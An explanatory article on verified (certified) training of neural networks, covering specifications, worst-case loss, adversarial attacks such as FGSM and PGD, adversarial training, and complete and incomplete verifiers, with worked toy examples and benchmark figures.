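# Verified Training of Neural Networks

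## Networks, specifications and worst-case inputs

Verified training fits a neural network to data while making it provably satisfy a stated property of its inputs and outputs. The proof covers every input in a given set, including inputs that no dataset contains. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses the name "verified training". Most later papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), call it "certified training".

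Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the property to be verified is robustness, meaning that a slight change to a picture should not change the classifier's answer. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained for verified robustness generally do far worse on unmodified inputs than networks trained the ordinary way.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For example, a network might classify pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The output is a list of ten numbers, one per digit.

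In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1), which returns 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1.

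Weighted sums and ReLUs together make f piecewise linear. For any fixed pattern of which neurons are on and which are off, f is a linear function plus a constant. The difficulty is that the number of patterns can reach 2 to the power of the number of ReLUs.

The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, or logits, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a statement about which class is predicted can be written in terms of the scores alone.

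The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. If a network gives a picture of a chair the scores 2 for "chair", 0.5 for "television" and −1 for "couch", the margin is 1.5. If the first two scores are swapped, the margin is −1.5 and the network misclassifies the chair as a television.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to fit a set of labelled examples, and a loss function measures the misfit on each one. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. For an input x of class k, with fⱼ(x) for the score of class j, it comes to

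L(f(x), k) = log(1 + Σ exp(fⱼ(x) − fₖ(x))),

where the sum runs over all classes j other than k. The correctly recognised chair has a loss of 0.24 and the mistaken one a loss of 1.74. Only differences between scores matter here: adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

### Why ordinary training and testing measure an average

Ordinary training lowers the mean of this loss over the training examples, and ordinary testing measures the share of unseen examples that the network gets wrong. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) state the assumption that justifies relying on these averages, namely that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a low error rate on a large test set is good evidence of a low error rate later, but it is no evidence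 that any particular input is safe. The assumption is also doubtful, because the distribution a network meets in use is not the one it trained on, as Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness*.

Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, show how far the average and the worst case can drift apart. Their example is a photograph of a sloth that a classifier recognises with more than 99% confidence. A second picture differs from it by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, and the classifier calls that one a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. (If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.0078 is about two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.)

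Such failures can also occur without an attacker. The same article describes software agents that on average navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as humans, but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes that random sampling almost never found.

A larger test set would help only a little. If each of the 784 pixels in one MNIST image can be made either slightly darker or slightly brighter, there are already 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. To draw a conclusion about all of them, one has to reason about f as a formula, which requires first writing down what f is supposed to do.

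### Specifications

A specification is a relation between inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a stated set. Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Training Verified Learners*, use this form:

for all x in S: c·f(x) + d ≤ 0.

S is the set of inputs, c is a list with one coefficient per output, and d is a single number. To compute c·f(x), multiply each output by its coefficient and add the results. Geometrically, every output that f produces on S must lie on one side of a flat boundary. The largest value of the left-hand side over S is the worst violation, and the specification holds exactly when that value is at most zero. Some properties require several such inequalities to hold at once, and a verifier (an algorithm that tries to prove specifications) can check them one by one.

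Robustness fits the form directly. Take a picture x of a 7. Its perturbation set is the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for it, and the usual choice is every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes this as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and calls ε the perturbation radius. Let S be this set. The 7 must win against nine other digits, which makes nine inequalities:

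fⱼ(x′) − f₇(x′) ≤ 0 for every digit j other than 7.

In each of them, c has a 1 in the position for digit j, a −1 in the position for 7 and zeros elsewhere, and d is 0. The inequality permits a tie; replacing ≤ with < rules ties out.

Perturbation sets can have shapes other than boxes. In *A Dual Approach*, Dvijotham and colleagues also allow an adversary to change at most k coordinates, each by at most ε. For text, Albarghouthi considers all sentences formed by replacing one word with a synonym. Whether ε is the right size cannot be determined mathematically, because it depends on a judgement about what an adversary can plausibly do.

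Monotonicity means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Albarghouthi's example is a house-price model, which should not lower its estimate when the floor area grows. Fix one house x° and let S contain every version of it with at least as much floor area and all else equal. The requirement is f(x°) − f(x) ≤ 0, so c is −1 and d is f(x°). *A Dual Approach* sets the problem up similarly. The number d now depends on the network, so it changes whenever training changes the weights. A proof for x° covers only larger versions of that one house.

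Both complications disappear if the input is a pair of houses (x, x′), where x has at least the floor area of x′ and matches it otherwise, and the output is the pair of prices (f(x), f(x′)). Then c is (−1, 1), d is 0, and one specification covers every house in the permitted range. This requires two copies of the network. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing specifications, long could not express this, so users had to merge the copies into one model beforehand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the language that accepts several applications of the same network.

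The property "never output this label here" is slightly harder to express. Albarghouthi imagines a robot that can move left, right, forward or backward, and that must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle on its right. S is the set of states with such an obstacle. *Training Verified Learners* lists properties of this kind among those that fit the linear form, which is true if "never" is defined carefully. The robot does not choose "right" if at least one of the other three actions scores higher. This condition joins three inequalities with "or", and a single linear inequality on the four scores cannot express it.

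One way out is to name a safe action in advance and demand that "left", say, always scores at least as high as "right" on S: f_right(x) − f_left(x) ≤ 0. This is stronger than necessary, because it condemns a robot that would have gone backward. An exact alternative is to add a final step to the network that computes

g(x) = f_right(x) − (the highest score of the other three actions).

The maximum of several numbers can be computed with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), so g is still a ReLU network. The specification is then g(x) ≤ 0, with c = 1 and d = 0. As before, a strict inequality excludes ties.

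The tools accept "and" and "or" directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the user describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists. Specifying the counterexample instead of the property swaps "and" with "or". A counterexample to robustness is an input on which digit 0 or digit 1 or any other wrong digit wins. A counterexample for the robot is a state in which "right" beats "left" and "forward" and "backward".

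None of these specifications captures what it is to recognise a digit or drive a robot well. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Albarghouthi goes further and calls a full definition unrealistic, since the reason people use learning for such tasks is that nobody can state them mathematically. Specifications therefore cover only parts of good behaviour, and a useless model can often satisfy them. For example, a price model that returns the same number for every house is monotone, and a robot that always goes left satisfies any rule against going right. So verified training has to fit the data as well as satisfy the specification, and much of its difficulty comes from the conflict between these two goals.

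### Worst-case loss and soundness

For a training example x of class k with perturbation set S(x), the worst-case loss is the highest loss over that set:

max L(f(x′), k) over all x′ in S(x).

With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a positive margin on the entire perturbation set. If the loss at some x′ is below log 2, the exponentials in its formula sum to less than 1, so each is less than 1 and every wrong class scores below the right one. The converse also holds for two classes, but with more classes the margin can be positive everywhere even when the worst-case loss is above log 2.

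In principle, verified training replaces the loss in ordinary training with the worst-case loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) presents it this way, but notes that computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as deciding whether the network is robust on S(x). That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Practical methods therefore approximate the worst-case loss with an attack or a bound. An attack searches S(x) for a bad input, and the loss it finds is never above the worst-case loss. A bound is a number guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case loss. Only a bound can support a proof, because an attack can miss a bad input.

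A proof also requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never reports a false property as proved. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the viewpoint of formal verification, explains that a sound verifier misses no violations but may raise false alarms. A program that answers "not proved" to every question is therefore sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful.

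Useful sound methods often compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output f can produce on S, then check the inequality on that whole set. If the set also includes outputs that f never produces, the check can fail for a true property. The property then goes unproved, but the method is still sound. Leaving out even one real output would make the method unsound, because the check could then pass for a false property.

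A verifier's soundness is hard to check because, when no tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether a claimed proof is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks trained to be wrong at 206 chosen inputs and right almost everywhere else, so that attacks would not easily find the planted errors. A verifier that claims a proof covering one of those inputs is shown to be unsound. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, penalises unsoundness heavily. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

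### A small example network

One network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

m(x) = max(0, x1 + t·x2) + max(0, x1 − t·x2) − 1.

The number t is a trainable weight that starts at 1. The output m is best read as the margin of a two-class classifier, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The correct class scores the sum of the two ReLUs, and the other class always scores 1.

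The nominal input is (1, 0), and each coordinate can move by up to 0.3 in either direction. The perturbation set is therefore a square, with x1 between 0.7 and 1.3 and x2 between −0.3 and 0.3. m must be greater than 0 at every point of the square. In the general form, c is −1 and d is 0, and the inequality is strict so that a tie counts as a failure.

At the nominal input, both neurons receive the value 1 and pass it on unchanged, so m(1, 0) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

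## Adversarially chosen inputs and adversarial training

A margin of 1 at (1, 0) leaves the rest of the square unchecked. If inputs arrived at random, testing a large enough sample of points would be sufficient for most purposes. The argument for a guarantee that covers every point has three premises. First, some inputs do not arrive at random, because a person or a process may be looking for ones that fail. Second, a low average error does not limit the error on inputs selected this way. Third, an unsuccessful search for failures does not prove that there are none. Most of the dispute is about who the attackers are and what they can change.

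### Who selects the inputs

People attack classifiers when they can profit from it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes spammers who put their text into images to get past filters, malware authors who disguise their code from detectors, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches, cropping or re-filming the picture so that an automatic system will not match it to the original.

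*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a doctored road sign, but concedes in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to attack such a car. The paper still advises defenders to assume that an attacker knows the network completely, including its weights. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

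The premise holds even when nobody is malicious, because a designer who wants to know how a system behaves at its worst is also looking for failures. Random tests are a poor way to find them. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Kohli and colleagues used a directed search to find bad environments for the navigating agents mentioned in the previous section. In minutes, the search found failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover or would have missed. They add that even a tiny failure probability is unacceptable in autonomous systems, where one mistake can have very serious consequences.

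The premise fails for systems where nobody gains from an error, single errors do little harm, and inputs keep coming from the distribution used for testing. For these systems, average performance is the right measure.

### What a low average error leaves open

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show that a network can have low average error and still misclassify most adversarially chosen inputs. Their network, trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the loss responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.3, accuracy dropped to 6.4%.

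An attacker could also submit unmodified digits. The same network misclassifies 0.8% of them, so someone who submits 100 random digits has about a 55% chance of causing at least one error. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works on any classifier with nonzero test error, given enough attempts.

Even a much lower test error may not protect a model from an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's error rate was below 10⁻⁸. This is possible because, in many dimensions, a region can have almost no volume and still lie close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved an equally tight result for photographs. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who partly dissents within the same paper, gives a more general reason. The points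 that FGSM produces form a set of zero volume, so random sampling would never hit it, yet most undefended models fail on those points with very high probability. The rarity of errors therefore hardly matters if an attacker can easily find them.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that larger models and datasets do not remove the problem either. In their view, adversarial examples lie, almost by design, where natural data never falls, so it is unclear why better performance on natural data should extend to them.

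### The objection that real attackers make large changes

Most robustness research assumes an attacker who is given a random test image and can change it by at most ε, usually measured per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this setup matches no known threat. They sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make a change that a human cannot detect. Others must only preserve the content (for example, a video of a boxing match must remain watchable), avoid looking suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and some can submit anything. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow the strictest rule and did not find one.

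"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" uses a stop sign as its best-known illustration. A subtle pattern that fools a car's vision system takes skill to make and may not work from every angle, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which works every time and sometimes happens in the wind. The paper also points out that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual distances.

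Gilmer and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At the time, nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around each digit, but by any amount. The digits stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

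Carlini and colleagues would not count this as breaking the defence, which never claimed to resist such changes, but they do count such results as evidence about how useful a defence is in practice. They accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones, but argue that a network that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. For an attacker who has to preserve content, this follows directly, because small changes are among those the attacker can make.

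Mangal and colleagues likewise treat robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement, and argue that a broader one is hard to define. Ideally the perturbation set would contain every image with the same meaning as the original, but nobody can write that set down. A second network could check whether two images have the same meaning, but an adversary could then fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second network would be worthless. Some larger changes can be described by a formula. A rotation, for example, depends on one angle, so a verifier can work with an interval of angles.

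These replies establish that robustness to small changes is necessary against many attackers, but not that it is worth what the defender gives up to get it. Gilmer and colleagues note that many defences raise the error on unmodified inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. If the attacker switches to larger changes, the defender has given up accuracy for very little. Evidence is mixed on whether training against small changes also protects against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues report that it seems not to, while Mangal and colleagues cite later findings that it sometimes does.

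The objection is strong against a particular choice of perturbation set but much weaker against the general demand for worst-case guarantees, because average accuracy is even less informative when attackers have more freedom. It hardly applies to the house-price rule of the previous section, since the set of larger houses comes from the meaning of the rule and involves no guess about an attacker.

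### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct response to selected inputs: attack the network during training and teach it the right answer on whatever the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form. With θ for the network's weights and biases, the goal is

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, k), of max L(f(x′), k) over all x′ in S(x).

This is ordinary training with the worst-case loss in place of the usual one. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD):

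1. Start at the example x, or at a random point of its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. For a box this means resetting any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
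5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α·sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. Training then updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at the final x′, as if it were the training example.

On the small network from the previous section, with t = 1, the PGD attack finds the smallest margin in the square. The gradient of m at (1, 0) is (2, 0), because the two contributions of x2 cancel. Raising the loss means lowering the margin, so PGD with α = 0.1 moves x1 to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7, where m is 0.4. A fourth step would reach 0.6, but the projection returns it to 0.7. Both ReLUs stay on throughout the square, so m equals 2·x1 − 1 everywhere in it, and its minimum is 0.4. We know this from the formula, since PGD would have returned its answer in the same way even if a lower value had existed elsewhere in the square.

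Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify training on attacked inputs. For smooth functions, the theorem implies that the gradient of the loss at a true maximiser gives a descent direction for the maximum loss. They admit that these conditions do not hold, because ReLUs are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. In their experiments, the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily.

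They also checked how much the starting point matters. For each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes), they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they concede that isolated points with a far higher loss may exist.

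Two of their other findings shaped later practice. Training against the one-step FGSM with a large ε failed because the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of inputs that FGSM generates and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that learned successfully under ordinary training sometimes gave every input the same class when trained against PGD, so robust classification evidently needs more capacity.

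The weakness of the method as a source of guarantees lies in the direction of its error. PGD returns a single point of the perturbation set, so the loss that adversarial training pushes down is never above the worst-case loss and may be far below it. That number can fall because the network has become less vulnerable, or because its failures have become harder for the attack to find, and the training signal is the same in both cases. Verified training errs in the other direction, as Kaulen and colleagues note. (Some later methods combine the two.)

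### A failure that the gradient does not reveal

A network with one input and three hidden ReLUs is enough to show how a search can miss. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1 − 200·[max(0, x − 0.19) − 2·max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.21)],

with nominal input 0 and a perturbation set running from −0.3 to 0.3. Below 0.19 all three ReLUs are off and m is 1. Between 0.19 and 0.2 only one of them is on, and m falls steeply, reaching 1 − 200·0.01 = −1 at x = 0.2. It then climbs just as steeply, and from 0.21 onwards the three terms cancel and m is 1 again. The network is wrong for every x between 0.195 and 0.205.

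PGD started at 0 finds no adversarial example because the gradient there is zero, so every step leaves x where it was. With cross-entropy on two classes, the loss at the point it returns is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31, while the worst-case loss is log(1 + e), about 1.31.

Training on the attacked input does not fix the fault. At x = 0 the three ReLUs are off, so the weights that create the dip receive no gradient. Training can change only the constant 1, which shifts the whole curve up or down without changing the dip's shape.

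Random starting points help somewhat. The failing interval has length 0.01 in a set of length 0.6, so a uniformly random starting point has a 1/60 chance of landing where m is negative. It has a 1/30 chance of landing on one of the dip's two slopes, from which small enough gradient steps lead to the bottom. Twenty random starts still all miss the dip about half the time.

With a single input, a grid of 100 evenly spaced points would be enough to find the failure, but this approach becomes impractical as inputs are added. If the failure required ten pixels each to fall within such a window, a random guess would hit it about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts, and a grid with the same spacing would have 10²⁰ points.

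The weights in this example are contrived, and the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that trained networks seldom look like this. But training can produce hidden errors, as it did in the 26 SoundnessBench networks described in the previous section.

### Defences that stronger attacks broke

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding failing inputs through testing gives a lower bound on how many exist, while security requires an upper bound. They cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

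A stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy of the same network. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network classified 95.6% of the digits correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Empirical robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the share of inputs that are truly safe, and as Mangal and colleagues stress, it depends on the attacks available at the time of the test.

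Simple reasoning can sometimes expose a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. An adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the class from that, so the attack used to measure the 70% must have been weak.

Failures of this kind were common between 2016 and 2018. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that Carlini and Wagner, in some cases with Athalye, showed to be weaker than first reported. Kohli and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues, among others, write that many models that had looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing a defence were quickly shown to be incorrect.

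A frequent cause was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the failures, much as the flat stretch around 0 does in the example above. Carlini and colleagues describe two ways around it. An attacker can estimate the gradients by querying the network and observing how its outputs change, or can use a different loss function with informative gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did.

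More broadly, they advise evaluating a defence with attacks designed specifically against it. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defences, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence that it is robust. As a sanity check, Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence should never look stronger against a more powerful attacker, since that attacker could always imitate the weaker one. If attacks succeed less often when the attacker can see the defence's weights than when it cannot, the evaluation was incomplete.

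Adversarial training held up better than most rival methods during this period. As of mid-2018, no one had broken its MNIST network within the stated limits, despite many attempts. The failed attempts are good evidence that the network is robust, but they don't prove it.

### What adversarial training achieves

Researchers now compare defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. This standard test makes results comparable and rules out the weakest evaluations. However, an attack designed for a particular defence may still succeed where AutoAttack fails, so the reported accuracies remain upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

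On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, accuracy on adversarially chosen inputs has risen a great deal. RobustBench lists a 2019 model at 59.53%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard, lists a 2023 model at 70.69%. The highest figure in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, is 75.28%, for a very large network that also classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 models in that survey date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

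Accuracy depends heavily on network size and perturbation radius. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a much smaller network trained with PGD reaches 46.95% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255, and 11.48% at 32/255.

ImageNet is harder because its photographs are larger and fall into a thousand classes. The usual radius there is half as large, 4/255. Bunzel finds an average robust accuracy of 46.69% over 30 models, and an average clean accuracy of 77.94% for the ten most robust. The best single robust accuracy is less certain, because Bunzel's figure captions give a maximum of 64% for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, while the text reports 75.28% for CIFAR-10.

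These results explain why adversarial training remains the most widely used defence. It needs only gradients, so it works with convolutional networks, vision transformers and future architectures, whether or not a verifier can handle them. The computation it requires is easy to predict. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes about eight times as much computation as standard training. The procedure doesn't require the network to be simple enough to verify, so the network can use its full capacity for the task.

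Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unmodified images somewhat. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of them right, 5.9 points more than the most robust model. Goodfellow suggests settling such trade-offs by asking how often an attacker will be present, since "never" is too optimistic and "always" too pessimistic. If an attack reduces the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0% and the robust model's to 75.28%, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. The true threshold may be higher, because 75.28% is the robust model's accuracy against four known attacks, and a better attack could only lower it.

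## Verifying a finished network and training a verifiable one

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, while verification gives a lower bound because it counts only the inputs for which robustness has been proved. A verifier takes a specification and a network with fixed weights, then proves that the specification holds, finds a counterexample, or fails to decide within the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that an undecided problem earns no points in VNN-COMP.

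### Why exact verification is hard

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, a network is linear, so standard methods can quickly find its lowest margin on the part of the input set where that pattern occurs. The small example network has two ReLUs and therefore four possible patterns. With t = 1, the first ReLU receives x1 + x2 and the second receives x1 − x2. Both inputs are at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 everywhere in the square, so both ReLUs are always active and the other three patterns never occur. So m is 2·x1 − 1 on the whole square, and the 0.4 that PGD found is its exact minimum.

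Larger networks rarely reduce to one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues also prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is in general as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

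Verifying a network is difficult because ReLUs can encode logic. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for "true". The expression 1 − max(0, c − a − b) is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for the other seven combinations, so it computes "a or b or not c". A network can add up n such clauses and subtract a − max(0, 2a − 1) for every input a. This penalty is 0 when the input is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output reaches n only if some assignment satisfies all n clauses. A verifier that can always tell whether the output stays below n can therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

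NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks to verify, and many others are much easier. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, and they proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Because difficulty varies between networks, verified training can look for weights that make a network easy to verify as well as accurate.

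### Incomplete and complete verifiers

An incomplete verifier avoids the patterns by computing a guaranteed lower bound on the lowest margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on the whole perturbation set. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. But the computation is fast, often taking about as long as running the network a few times.

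A complete verifier always reaches a decision if it has enough time. Most of the leading ones use branch and bound:

1. Compute a bound for the whole input set. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming that a chosen ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other.
3. Compute a bound for each half, discard any half that is now proved, and look for counterexamples in the rest.
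4. Keep splitting until nothing is left, a counterexample appears or the time runs out.

Each split usually tightens the bounds, because a ReLU with a known state is linear. Once every ReLU has a known state, the bound can be exact, so the procedure must eventually finish.

The network with the hidden dip, on which PGD failed in the previous section, shows how this works. Its margin is 1 − 200·[max(0, x − 0.19) − 2·max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.21)], for x between −0.3 and 0.3. A crude bound takes the worst value of each ReLU separately and gives −39, which is too loose to show whether the margin can be negative. The verifier then splits on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, x is at most 0.19, the other two are also inactive, and the margin is 1. If it is active, the verifier splits on the second. When the second is inactive, x lies between 0.19 and 0.2 and the margin is 1 − 200·(x − 0.19),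 which falls to −1 at x = 0.2, so the verifier finds a counterexample after two splits.

If the factor were 50 instead of 200, the margin would fall only to 0.5 and the property would be true. The first bound, −9, would still be too low to prove it. A third split, on the last ReLU, would leave four pieces with lowest margins of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which prove the property because all four are positive.

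*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex can also be seen as a form of branch and bound. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable, repairs violated constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases when repairs are not enough. Newer tools rely much more on fast bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tightens them by gradient ascent, and includes the assumptions made at each split when computing the bounds.

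The same competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, tries two incomplete methods and otherwise returns "unknown". It came ninth of 13 tools. Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that even complete methods often cannot settle hard properties within any reasonable computing budget.

### Two ways in which checking afterwards fails

A network can be trained normally and then checked with a verifier. One problem with this approach is that the trained network may not satisfy the specification. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that even an efficient verifier is then of limited use, because "it does not provide any information on how the network should be modified". They conclude that the specification has to be part of training.

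Their wording is slightly too strong, since a counterexample does contain some information. In the dip example, training on x = 0.2 would produce a gradient that shrinks the dip, so a developer could alternate between verifying and retraining. But each run of the verifier supplies only one bad input, and correcting the network there may create a failure somewhere else. Each run may also take many minutes, in which ordinary training processes thousands of examples.

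The other problem is that the specification may be true but too hard to prove. There are then no counterexamples to train on, so the developer needs a network with similar behaviour but a simpler proof. Ordinary training doesn't favour such networks. Adversarial training doesn't either, because its loss depends only on the inputs that the attack finds. Two networks with the same loss on those inputs can differ greatly in how many ReLUs change state within the perturbation sets, and so in how many cases a verifier may have to examine.

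### An adversarially trained teacher and its verified student

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. In each pair, the teacher is adversarially trained, and the student learns from the teacher's outputs and from interval bounds on its own outputs. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the teacher classifies 88.67% of unmodified images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but a verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The student classifies 79.21% of unmodified images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and a verifier proves robustness for 65.08%.

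The comparison covers five settings. TinyImageNet, the largest dataset, has small photographs in 200 classes. In every setting, the verifier proved nothing for the teacher on the first ten inputs.

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy, teacher / student | Accuracy under attack, teacher / student | Certified accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 99.25% | 98.97% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
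| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 98.85% | 93.83% / 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 72.41% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 41.99% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 40.06% | 33.16% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

The share of test images on which a network is robust lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255, these limits are 3.31 percentage points apart. For the teacher, the attack gives an upper limit of 72.41%, but there is no useful lower limit. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can currently show it.

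Ten images are a small sample. A verifier that could certify a quarter of the teacher's test images would still fail on all ten of a random sample about once in 18 tries. But most of the teachers, including this one, come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a shared code library and benchmark for verified training. Mao and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial training in the same five settings and could not certify any of the first ten inputs for any of the ten networks. A high certification rate is therefore very unlikely.

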